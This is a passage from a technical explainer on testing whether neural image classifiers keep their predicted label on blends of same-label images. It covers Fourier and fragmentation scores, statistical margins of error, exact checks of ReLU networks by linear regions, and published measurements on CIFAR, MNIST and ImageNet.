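where pₖ(t) is the probability of label k at the t-th image on the line. The researchers averaged these sizes over the labels and computed the share of the total that belonged to frequencies above 0.05. A frequency of 0.05 means one full cycle every 20 images, so the score is the share of the variation that repeats faster than that. They kept the distance between neighbouring images constant, as the previous section described, and the cut-off therefore corresponds to the same distance in the input space on every line.

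The method was checked on an artificial function that adds a wave of known frequency to the correct label. The measured share rose as the frequency increased.

The Fourier score detects rapid fluctuations that don't change the label, but it can miss a slow change that does. Suppose there are two labels, and over 100 images along the line the probability of the shared one falls smoothly from 1 to 0.1 and returns to 1 in a single cosine wave. The other label is predicted on about 46 per cent of the line, but the score is zero because the wave's frequency, 0.01, is below the cut-off. When the question is whether the label is kept, the Fourier score is best used as a supplement to label retention.

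### Patches on a plane

Three images that don't lie on one line define a plane, which gives a tester a two-dimensional sample of the classifier's decision regions. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, chose 500 random triplets of training images, each from a single class, and classified 2,500 evenly spaced points on each plane. They then computed three quantities:

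- *Fragmentation* is the number of separate single-label patches. One patch is the minimum.
- *Foreign-region coverage* is the share of the area in patches that contain none of the three images.
- *Foreign-class coverage* is the share of the area in patches whose label differs from that of all three images.

An isolated patch of "cat" on a plane through three cat images adds to foreign-region coverage but not to foreign-class coverage. Counting patches can also give a very different impression from measuring their area. A single "dog" patch covering 40 per cent of a "cat" plane gives a fragmentation of 2, while ten specks that together cover 1 per cent give 11.

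These scores also cover points that are not blends. Blends of three images fill the triangle between them, but Mouton and colleagues sampled a rectangle around that triangle. The triangle takes up at most half of the rectangle, so at least half of the points are not blends, because at least one image has a negative weight. Even a linear classifier can produce several patches on the rectangle, although it produces exactly one on the triangle if all three images have the same predicted label. To measure stability under mixing, a tester should therefore discard the points outside the triangle and choose triplets that share a predicted label.

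The number of patches counted also depends on the grid's resolution. A patch smaller than the gap between grid points may not show up, and if a thin bridge between two parts of a patch falls between grid points, one patch may look like two. Even patches that are separate on the plane may be connected by a path that leaves the plane.

### What the scores cost

The amount of computation depends mostly on how many inputs the network has to classify. The table gives this number for 1,000 pairs or, for the plane, 1,000 triplets.

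| Score | Points per pair or triplet | Inputs to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint accuracy | 1 | 1,000 |
| Response curve, Gi-score (as in the P and Q example) | 5 | 5,000 |
| Label retention rate | 10 | 10,000 |
| Whole-line retention, label changes (fine grid) | 100 | 100,000 |
| Fourier share | 50 to 100 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Fragmentation and coverage | 2,500 | 2,500,000 |

The 10,000 inputs for label retention match the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. For each mixing weight, Schiff and colleagues used 180 batches of 128 images, which make at most 11,520 pairs. They finished well within five minutes per network on one graphics processor. For networks of that size, only the plane scores take enough computation to influence the choice.

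### How many pairs are enough

A score from a sample of pairs is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to testing language models, sets out formulas that carry over directly. If each pair either passes or fails, and a share p of n independent pairs pass, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 80 per cent of 1,000 pairs,

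1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.025

so the result is 80 per cent, plus or minus 2.5 points. To halve that margin, the tester needs four times as many pairs.

The tester calculates the margin of error from the number of pairs rather than the number of blends, because neighbouring blends are nearly the same picture and tend to pass or fail together. With ten blends from each of 1,000 pairs, counting every blend would give a margin of only 0.8 points. If all ten blends in each pair always agreed, the nine extra blends would add no information and the correct margin would still be 2.5 points. For the label retention rate, the tester first finds the share of each pair's blends that keep the label, then divides the standard deviation of those shares by √n, where n is the number of pairs. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues similarly based their error bars on whole paths.

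The mistake can be large. Miller examined reading tests in which many questions concern the same passage. On one test, the standard error that accounted for this grouping was about three times the naive one.

Pairs that share an image are not independent. The simplest remedy is to use each image only once, so that 1,000 pairs take 2,000 images. If images are reused, the number of images is a safer value for the sample size n than the number of pairs. Tětková and colleagues used the number of images as n for a related score.

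When every pair passes, p = 1 and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the result were certain. It is better to work out which failure rates are still plausible. If 0.3 per cent of all pairs failed, the chance of drawing 1,000 passes in a row would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Zero failures in 1,000 pairs is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and zero in 100 with a rate of up to about 3 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for samples smaller than a few hundred and compares it with alternatives, including the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals.

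Two networks being compared should classify the same pairs, because some pairs are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted. Suppose each network keeps the label for 80 per cent of 1,000 pairs. The margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 3.5 points if the pairs are drawn separately for each network, but falls to about 2.5 points if the pairs are the same and the results have a correlation of 0.5.

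None of these margins covers differences between training runs. Two networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights may get different scores, and testing more pairs won't reveal this variation. Mouton and colleagues trained their networks from three starting points for this reason, and a tester should probably do at least that before attributing a difference in scores to the design.

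### Classifiers that favour one label

A classifier that always answers "cat" scores 100 per cent on label retention and whole-line retention. It has zero label changes, a Fourier share of zero and the minimum fragmentation of 1. Untrained networks can come close to this, as the first section noted, and Mouton and colleagues found very low fragmentation in them.

Scores based on true labels partly guard against rewarding a classifier that labels every input "cat". With ten equally common classes, this classifier does poorly, with a midpoint accuracy of 10 per cent and a Gi-score of 0.90. But if the tester keeps only pairs that the classifier labels correctly, all the remaining pairs are cats, and every midpoint prediction counts as correct.

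A strong preference for one label can inflate retention even if the classifier's answers have nothing to do with the image. Imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives label k at random with probability pₖ. If the tester pools all same-label pairs, its expected retention rate is

Σₖ pₖ³ / Σₖ pₖ²

because pairs with label k turn up in proportion to pₖ², and each blend then repeats that label with probability pₖ. With ten equally likely labels the result is 10 per cent. With "cat" at 90 per cent and "dog" at 10 per cent, it is (0.729 + 0.001)/(0.81 + 0.01), or 89 per cent. A reported retention rate of 89 per cent could therefore be impressive or worthless.

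Interpreting a retention score requires at least two other figures, the classifier's accuracy on unmixed images and the share of its predictions that go to each label. Those shares determine the random baseline. Separate scores for each label are also useful, because one very common label can hide failures in the others.

Scores from different data sets are hard to compare because the baseline depends on the number of classes. Equally likely random answers keep the label 10 per cent of the time with ten classes but only 0.1 per cent with a thousand. Tětková and colleagues caution that their convexity scores depend on the number of classes and on how many inputs the model assigns to each, and they estimated a baseline by assigning labels at random.

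Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured their Fourier share on lines between images of different classes as well as on lines within a class. The lines between classes provide another check, because a constant classifier scores zero on both kinds of line, while a classifier that separates the classes has to change its output somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a truck.

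## Proving that the prediction holds along the whole line

Testing a grid of blends can miss a label change between two grid points, but for ReLU networks a tester can determine whether the prediction holds for every blend. The network is nonlinear as a whole, but it computes a single affine function within certain parts of the input space, so the proof for linear classifiers applies within each of those parts.

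### Activation patterns and linear regions

The *activation pattern* of an input is which ReLU neurons are on and which are off for that input. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write the pattern as a string with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. In the two-neuron classifier described earlier, whose neurons are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the input 3 has the pattern 10, the input −2 has 01, and the input 0 has 00.

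The inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*. Within it, each neuron either always passes its total on unchanged or always outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so the whole network reduces to one affine map. A linear region can be written as a list of inequalities, one per neuron. Stargalla and colleagues describe a network with two inputs, x and y, and six neurons in two layers. For the pattern 110110, the first layer gives the inequalities x > 0 and y > 0, and the second adds y > x. The network's output is −x throughout this region.

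Linear regions differ from decision regions, although the two are easy to confuse. Inputs with the same activation pattern can receive different labels. In the two-neuron classifier, the inputs 0.5 and 3 share the pattern 10, but 0.5 is labeled B and 3 is labeled A. Mixing can also preserve a shared label when the inputs have different patterns, as it does for −0.5 and 0.5, which both receive B along with every blend of them.

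Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, reserve "activation region" for inputs with the same activation pattern and define linear regions by the function the network computes. Under the loosest of the six definitions, all inputs on which the network computes the same affine function belong to one region, wherever they lie.

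That definition is too loose to guarantee that the prediction stays the same when two inputs are mixed. Suppose logit A is always 0.5 and logit B is ReLU(1 − |x|), which is 1 at x = 0 and zero beyond −1 and 1. Around both −2 and 2, the logits are constant at 0.5 and 0, so the network computes the same function in both places and predicts A. At the midpoint, 0, logit B is 1, so the network predicts B. The activation patterns at −2 and 2 differ because different neurons compute |x| on the two sides.

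### Two inputs with the same label and the same pattern

Geng and colleagues proved that if two inputs have the same predicted label and the same activation pattern, every blend of them also has that label. They proved this by following a blend through the network layer by layer.

1. A first-layer neuron computes the total t(x) = w · x + b before applying the ReLU. Its total at the blend is (1 − λ)t(x₁) + λt(x₂). If the neuron is on at both inputs, this is an average of two positive numbers, so the neuron is on at the blend. If it is off at both, neither total is positive, so the average isn't either, and the neuron stays off.
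2. A neuron that is on outputs its total, so its output at the blend is the weighted average of its outputs at the two inputs. A neuron that is off outputs zero in all three cases, and zero is the average of zero and zero.
3. The second layer therefore receives a blend, in the same proportions, of what it received for the two inputs. Steps 1 and 2 apply to it as well, and then to every later layer.
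4. The logits are affine in the last hidden layer's outputs, so each logit at the blend is the weighted average of its values at x₁ and x₂. The shared label leads every rival at both inputs, and an average of two positive leads is positive.

For example, a neuron with totals of 2 and 6 at the two inputs has a total of 3 at λ = 0.25 and outputs 3. The argument fails for a neuron that switches on or off between the inputs. If its totals are 4 and −4, its outputs are 4 and 0, which average 2. At an equal blend of the inputs, however, its total is 0 and it outputs 0, so later layers no longer receive a blend of the outputs at the two inputs.

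The proof also gives the same minimum lead as in a linear classifier, namely the smaller of the leads at the two inputs.

Geng and colleagues extended the guarantee to any number of inputs with the same label and pattern. The set of all blends of a collection of inputs is its *convex hull*, which is a line segment for two inputs and a triangle for three (unless they lie on one line). The whole hull keeps the label because any blend can be built by adding one input at a time. For example, suppose three inputs are blended with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Mixing the first two with weights 0.625 and 0.375 gives a point that has the shared label, by the theorem, and the shared pattern, by step 1 of the proof applied at each layer. The theorem therefore applies again when that point is mixed with the third input, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, to give the full blend.

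To check the two-input theorem in practice, Geng and colleagues trained networks with only 30 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They classified 1,000 blends of each qualifying pair they found, and every blend kept the label. The networks were poor classifiers, with accuracies of 32.27 per cent on MNIST and 29.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Qualifying pairs become scarce in larger, more accurate networks.

The examples also include pairs that the networks misclassified, five from each data set. Their blends kept the wrong label all the way from one image to the other. The proof does not use the true label, so it applies to incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

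### What removing the biases adds

Geng and colleagues present the theorem as a benefit of removing the bias terms from a network, and they write that such guarantees "hardly exist" for normal networks. But the proof above includes a bias b in every neuron, so the theorem also holds for ordinary ReLU networks. As with the constants in a linear classifier, a bias of 3 contributes 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3 to the weighted average, the same amount it contributes at the blend. Hanin and Rolnick likewise proved that the set of inputs with a given pattern is convex in networks with biases.

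Removing the biases does add the invariance to scaling mentioned earlier. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number s multiplies every first-layer total by s. Because ReLU(su) = s × ReLU(u), it also multiplies every first-layer output by s, and the same happens in each later layer up to the logits. This does not change which logit is highest. With a bias, the total becomes s(w · x) + b. As s shrinks, the bias dominates, and the network increasingly tends to give every image the label it gives a completely black one.

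Geng and colleagues measured the effect by multiplying the pixel values of test images by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, at four of these factors.

| Data set and network | Biases, × 1 | Biases, × 0.25 | Biases, × 0.1 | Biases, × 0.01 | No biases, any factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.12% | 87.07% | 79.52% | 16.34% | 88.27% |
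| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89.10% | 67.10% | 24.16% | 10.00% | 89.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 67.62% | 19.86% | 4.16% | 1.01% | 67.33% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 75.37% | 66.72% | 47.27% | 0.21% | 73.82% |

(Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. ResNets are deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers.)

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on ImageNet and almost not at all on the other data sets. Geng and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on darkened copies of the images. The networks with biases then roughly matched those without biases at factors from 0.25 to 0.01, but still did badly at 0.001 and below.

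To get this invariance, a tester has to remove more than the bias parameters. Batch normalisation, a common layer that standardises a network's internal values, also breaks the invariance because it subtracts one stored number and adds another. Geng and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-100 network, and on ImageNet they did without it mainly by using a special initialisation scheme. Subtracting an average image before classification has the same effect as a bias if the tester scales the original pixels.

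For two inputs with the same label and pattern, removing the biases enlarges the set of safe mixtures. With positive weights a and c,

ax₁ + cx₂ = (a + c) × [a/(a + c) × x₁ + c/(a + c) × x₂]

The expression in brackets is an ordinary blend, so it keeps the label by the theorem. Multiplying it by a + c doesn't change the label in a network without biases, so the weights don't need to add up to one. For instance, a tester can multiply a faded blend by 1.4 to restore its contrast, and the guarantee still applies.

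Without a shared pattern, however, invariance to scaling is not enough. Take two inputs, u and v, and a classifier with logits

logit A = |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u)
logit B = |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v)

The network has no biases, so scaling an input never changes its label. The inputs (2, 1) and (−2, 1) both have logits of 2 and 1, so both get label A. Their midpoint, (0, 1), has logits of 0 and 1, so it gets label B, as does every blend with a mixing weight between 0.25 and 0.75. The theorem does not apply here because the two inputs have different patterns, 1010 and 0110.

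### Which layers the proof covers

The proof works for any layer that turns a blend of two inputs into the same blend of its two outputs. Convolutions, average pooling and skip connections do this. So does batch normalisation after training, because it then uses frozen statistics and is an affine map (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *AffineLens*). During training, its output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch.

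Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, needs more care. Geng and colleagues state that the theorem carries over to convolutional networks as long as multiplying a layer's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Max pooling meets that condition, but the condition is too weak. Suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, and a classifier computes

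logit A = max(p, q)
logit B = 0.6(p + q)

The images (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have logits of 3 for A and 2.4 for B, so both receive label A. If the network applies ReLUs to the pixels first, every ReLU is on for both images. The equal blend of the two images is (2, 2), with logits of 2 for A and 2.4 for B, so it receives label B. The label changes because the larger pixel is p in one image and q in the other, even though the images share an on/off pattern and the classifier has no biases.

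The remedy is to extend the activation pattern to include which pixel is largest in each pooling window. If the same pixel is largest at both images, its lead over the others in the window is positive at both and therefore at every blend. Some other activation functions need a similar extension. The hard tanh, for example, is flat, then sloping, then flat again, so the pattern has to include which of the three pieces each neuron is on. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the resulting regions are convex for any piecewise linear activation function.

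Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so no finite list of on/off states makes the network affine. Attention, the main mechanism in transformers, causes the same difficulty. It weights parts of its input by scores computed from the input itself, and it turns those scores into weights with the softmax function, which Huchette and colleagues note is not piecewise linear. (A softmax applied to the final logits doesn't change the predicted label, since it preserves their order.) Networks with smooth activations or attention may keep labels under mixing just as well as ReLU networks do, but the theorem doesn't show it.

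### Why the hull rarely contains a new image

The convex-hull version of the theorem covers infinitely many inputs but very few new photographs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested whether images from the test sets of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet lie in the convex hull of the training images, meaning that they are blends of those images. When the researchers kept only a few pixel values from each image, many test images lay in the hull. As they kept more values, the proportion fell exponentially and became negligible well short of the full image. Their largest patches had 147 values, about 5 per cent of a CIFAR image.

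Using a network's internal features instead of pixels helped only when few features were used. With 10 features selected at random from the 512 in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, 92 per cent of CIFAR test images lay in the hull. With 20 features, 21 per cent did, and with 30, none did.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to lie in the hull of the existing points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR image, that is about 10⁴⁵⁹ points. Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, so the number is only an illustration. According to Balestriero and colleagues, the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data.

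*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also reports that classifying the CIFAR-10 test images requires going outside the training set's hull, by about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter, but describes the images as not too far outside. The theorem applies only to the hull of inputs with the same label and pattern, which is much smaller than the hull of a whole training set. In practice, it guarantees the prediction for blends of those inputs, but offers almost no guarantee for a new photograph.

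### Checking a pair with different patterns

In most pairs of interest, the two inputs have different activation patterns, but the line between them can be cut into pieces that each have a single pattern. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds these pieces. For a ReLU network, it works as follows.

1. Compute each first-layer neuron's total at both inputs. Call the totals t₀ and t₁. The total changes at a constant rate along the line, so if t₀ and t₁ have opposite signs, the neuron switches at λ = t₀/(t₀ − t₁).
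2. Sort these switching points, or *breakpoints*. They cut the line into pieces on which no first-layer neuron switches.
3. On each piece, the first layer's output also moves along a straight line. Use the outputs at the two ends of the piece as the endpoints for the second layer, and find where its neurons switch. Convert each result to a mixing weight by proportion. A switch a quarter of the way along the piece from λ = 0.2 to λ = 0.6, for instance, is at λ = 0.3.
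4. Repeat for the remaining layers, cutting the pieces further each time.

The shared label holds along the whole line exactly when it has the highest logit at both inputs and at every breakpoint, so it is enough to compute the logits at those points.

Checking the ends of each piece is enough. No neuron switches inside a piece, so the averaging formula applies, and the shared label's lead at any point is a weighted average of its leads at the two ends. If both leads are positive, the lead is positive everywhere on the piece. The formula also holds at the breakpoints, where the switching neuron's total is zero, because the neuron outputs zero there whether the tester counts it as on or off.

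Because the lead changes in a straight line within each piece, a lead that goes from a positive value p at one end to a negative value −n at the other reaches zero at a fraction p/(p + n) of the way along. Repeating this calculation for each rival label gives the exact share of the line that keeps the label. Comparing the remaining logits in the same way gives the number of label changes. None of these results depends on a grid of mixing weights.

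In the two-neuron classifier, for example, as the input moves from −2 to 3, the first neuron's total goes from −2 to 3 and the second's from 2 to −3. Both totals reach zero at λ = 0.4, so one breakpoint divides the line into two pieces.

| Mixing weight λ | Blend | Logit A | Logit B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

On the first piece, A's lead falls from 1 to −1 and reaches zero halfway, at λ = 0.2. On the second, it rises from −1 to 2 and reaches zero a third of the way along, at λ = 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6. The network therefore doesn't predict A for any λ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the prediction holds on exactly 60 per cent of the line. Checking only the two original inputs would miss this failure, because A leads at both.

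This network has only one hidden layer, so it doesn't need step 3. Suppose a second layer contains a neuron that computes ReLU(|x| − 1). Its total before the ReLU is 1 at λ = 0, −1 at λ = 0.4 and 2 at λ = 1, so it switches off at λ = 0.2 and on again at λ = 0.6. A first-layer neuron can switch only once along a line, but a neuron in a later layer can switch several times, so the algorithm has to search each piece separately.

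Max pooling requires one more kind of breakpoint. The algorithm follows the line until another value in the window exceeds the current maximum, splits the line there, and continues with the new maximum.

Sotoudeh and Thakur examined an aircraft collision-avoidance network from the ACAS Xu family, varying the distance to an oncoming plane. Along most of one stretch the network advised a weak left turn, but the exact method revealed an interval within it where the advice was a strong left turn. Sampling at the density they had chosen missed this interval.

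### What the exact check costs

Restricting the network to a line makes the check practical. A single hidden layer with 100 neurons cuts a line into at most 101 pieces. In a 3,072-dimensional input space, the same layer generally produces 2¹⁰⁰ linear regions, or about 10³⁰. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions of the whole space is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of counting problems that researchers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

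Depth greatly increases the worst-case number of pieces along a line. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this number grows at most in proportion to dˡ for l ReLU layers of d neurons each. Typical numbers are far lower. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the total number of neurons. They expected the number to stay far below exponential after training too, and their experiments supported this.

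For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur divided the lines between test images and a completely black image into pieces. The lines had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces for the three networks, with some outliers left out. Computing the logits at 14,100 breakpoints is roughly as much work as classifying 14,100 blends, compared with 100 blends for a fine grid. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so checking them takes less computation.

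In 2019, running on ordinary processors without graphics processors, the algorithm often took seconds per line, even for networks with more than 60,000 neurons. At five seconds each, 1,000 pairs would take a little under an hour and a half. Large ImageNet networks took more than an hour per line, mostly because of their very large max-pooling layers. Storing the internal values at thousands of breakpoints could require hundreds of gigabytes, so the program processed such lines in sections.

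A tester can save much of this work by trying an ordinary grid first. Only the pairs that pass need the exact check, unless the tester also wants to know exactly where the label changes.

For networks too large for exact methods, approximate methods such as ApproxLine (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*) can still give guarantees. ApproxLine can certify that a property holds along an entire line segment, or bound the fraction of the segment where it holds. Applied to the segment between two images, it would give upper and lower bounds on the pair's label retention rate. These bounds may be loose, so a pair that ApproxLine cannot certify may still keep its label along the whole segment.

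### Rounding errors

The method is exact mathematically, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the calculated breakpoints are slightly off. Sotoudeh and Thakur found these errors small and unlikely to matter in practice. They could matter when the shared label barely leads at some breakpoint. A smallest lead of 0.0000001 could be positive only because of rounding, which is much less of a concern with a lead of 0.5. Reporting the smallest lead along with the result lets readers see how close the case was, and repeating the calculation in higher precision may settle a close one.

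Saving the blends as image files introduces a larger discrepancy. Most image formats store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each pixel of a saved blend can be off by up to half a unit. The saved image is then slightly off the line, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. Since trained networks can have decision boundaries very close to their inputs, a tester should blend the images at full precision and pass the result directly to the network.

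### From lines to planes

The same approach works for blends of three images. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) breaks a network into linear functions on low-dimensional sets of inputs, and is used in the paper to draw decision boundaries. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the linear regions and decision boundaries inside a chosen polygon. Each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into smaller ones. Within each smaller polygon, the second-layer neurons also switch along straight lines and cut it further, and so on through the network.

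For a mixing test, the starting polygon is the triangle with the three images at its corners. The logits are affine on each final piece, so checking its corners is enough, just as checking the two ends of each segment is enough on a line. If the shared label has the largest logit at every corner of every piece, it also does so at every blend of the three images. Unlike a patch count, this result does not depend on grid resolution.

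A plane contains many more regions than a line. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions of fully connected networks trained on MNIST, using planes through the origin and two training images. The number was roughly half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. By that rule, a network with 1,000 neurons would have about 500,000 regions on such a plane. Convolutional networks can have many more regions for their size. Humayun and colleagues found 318 regions on one plane through MNIST data for a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters, and 8,814 for a convolutional network with 39,780.

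SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions in a network with random weights and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. For VGG16, a deep convolutional network with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. The triangle between three photographs probably contains far more than that, so checking many triplets exactly in a network of this size would be slow. Most of the calculations also need double precision, which takes more memory. Humayun and colleagues replaced max pooling with simpler layers in their VGG networks, so the timing does not include the computation that max pooling requires.

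AffineLens works in more than two dimensions. Wei and colleagues start from a bounded part of the full input space and move from each region to its neighbours, using linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) to find which neurons switch there. This method could in principle check the hull of four or more images, but the number of regions it must visit can grow very quickly with each added dimension.

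## How often trained classifiers keep the label

An exact check covers only one pair at a time, so researchers have to test many pairs on trained networks to learn how often ordinary pairs keep their label. They have mostly sampled blends of each pair, which can miss label changes between samples, so their figures for how often the label holds along the whole line are upper limits. The measurements from 2017 to 2020 are now of historical interest, because far more accurate networks have replaced the ones tested.

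### Blends of two images and of five

Fawzi and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a random blend of two ImageNet validation images with the same predicted label has about an 80 per cent probability of keeping that label. Blends of five or more images usually lost it.

The 80 per cent is the share of blends that kept their label. The share of pairs that kept it along the whole line between the two images could be much lower. Fawzi and colleagues wrote that straight paths between validation images "overwhelmingly" stay in the region, which suggests that it was not much lower, but they gave no figure. Random guessing among 1,000 equally common labels would keep the label only 0.1 per cent of the time, so the networks did far better than chance, but they still failed on a fifth of the blends.

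Adding images makes the test harder because the blend resembles each of its sources less. If every set of weights is equally likely, the largest weight averages 75 per cent with two images but only 46 per cent with five. Blends that look like one photograph with a faint overlay are therefore common with two images and rare with five. Contrast also falls as the number of images rises.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. Blending five images takes four rounds of two-way mixing. If each round independently had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the label, the chance that all four would keep it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The rounds are not independent, and after the first round one of the inputs is already a blend, but the calculation shows that a classifier can keep the label for most pairs and still lose it for most groups of five.

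Fawzi and colleagues also looked for a reason why pairs do so well. Using two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they identified 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly near many different images. Noise in these directions changed far more labels than noise in the remaining ones. They then measured how much of a given change to an image lies in the 200 sensitive directions, as a fraction of the change's length:

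| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The line from one image to another therefore runs mostly in directions that have little effect on the network's output. This makes a label change less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a tenth of a long line can be longer than two thirds of a tiny perturbation.

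### Lines that leave a class and come back

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested a network that only distinguished ships from planes. They drew a line between every pair of correctly classified ships in the CIFAR-10 test set, and on 89 per cent of the lines the network predicted "ship" from end to end. They based the spacing of the blends on a bound on how fast the network's output can change, which is less likely to miss a change of label than an arbitrary grid.

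Unusually, the network's inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise an image's patterns at different scales. Its test accuracy was 84.05 per cent. The coefficients are linear functions of the pixels, so a straight line between two images is also a straight line between their coefficients. The number of labels matters more when comparing this network with those of Fawzi and colleagues. With two equally common labels, random answers keep the label at half of all blends, so the 89 per cent doesn't show that this network was more stable than theirs.

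The broken lines were unevenly distributed. The ship with the fewest unbroken lines had 220. The test set contains 1,000 ships, and roughly 840 were in the comparison if the network recognised ships about as well as it recognised the test images overall. On that estimate, that ship had unbroken lines to only about a quarter of the others, compared with an average of 89 per cent. A few images may account for many of the broken lines, which is another reason not to treat pairs that share an image as independent.

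Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets*, examined which same-class image pairs lose their label when mixed, using standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training images that were similar or nearly identical had no decision boundary between them. The line between dissimilar images of the same class left the correct class and later re-entered it.

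Yousefzadeh gave no failure rate, and the examples of dissimilar pairs were extreme. They included the two least similar pairs in CIFAR-100's "aquarium fish" class, as measured by the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical images. These pairs scored −0.54 and −0.50, more than four standard deviations below the class average of 0.09. A strongly negative score means that one image tends to be bright where the other is dark, so blending them cancels much of the contrast. If their pixels had a correlation of −0.5, for example, an equal blend would keep only half the contrast. Fading each image separately, as described earlier, would help show whether low contrast alone explains these failures.

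A line between two images with the same label can pass through several other classes before it returns to that label. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated one that crosses four other regions.

### Lines from training images to test images

*Neural Expansion* (2026) contains more recent measurements. For each test image, the researchers took training images of the class the network predicted for it. They then checked the network's prediction along the straight line from each training image to the test image, typically in steps of a hundredth of the line's length. Their score, "ray coverage", is the percentage of lines on which the prediction never changes, so it is whole-line retention for pairs of one training image and one test image. Because they matched the test image's predicted label with the training image's true label, a few pairs probably did not share a predicted label.

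The table shows the results for 100 test images per network.

| Network and data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 46.8% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 35.6% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 32.3% | 88.5% |

After training, coverage varied little across five random starts, from 88.8 to 89.0 per cent for the fully connected network and from 96.7 to 97.0 per cent for the convolutional network on MNIST. Before training, it ranged from 13 to almost 100 per cent for the fully connected network and from 24 to 95 per cent for the convolutional network, probably because some untrained networks give nearly every image the same label.

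*Neural Expansion* also reports coverage of only 0.3 to 1.2 per cent for lines between inputs from different classes. This adds little, because any accurate classifier has to change its prediction somewhere on such a line.

When the researchers shuffled the MNIST labels and trained the fully connected network on them, coverage was only 17 to 24 per cent. The network design and the images were the same, so the high coverage of the normally trained network depends on labels that match the appearance of the images. Some of the drop may have occurred because the network failed to memorise some of the shuffled labels, so the lines from those training images started with the wrong prediction.

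In the examples plotted for the digit 6, the stable lines show one class throughout, while the broken lines often pass through several. The stable lines also run through wide regions. At five points along each of 100 stable lines, the researchers moved away from the line in 20 random perpendicular directions until the label changed. The typical distance was 1.39 times the line's length for the convolutional MNIST network and 1.01 times for the Fashion-MNIST one. These regions may still contain adversarial examples, because random directions can easily miss the few in which a small change flips the label.

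*Neural Expansion* offers an explanation similar to that of Fawzi and colleagues. It ranks input directions by how strongly a small step in each changes the last hidden layer. The direction that increases the network's error fastest often lay 80 to 95 per cent within the top five, whereas the difference between two images typically lay only 20 to 40 per cent within them. Both studies therefore found that the path to another image avoids the most sensitive directions better than an attack does. But 20 to 40 per cent is still a large share for five directions out of hundreds or thousands, so image differences avoid them less well than random noise would. Fawzi and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because the two studies defined sensitivity differently.

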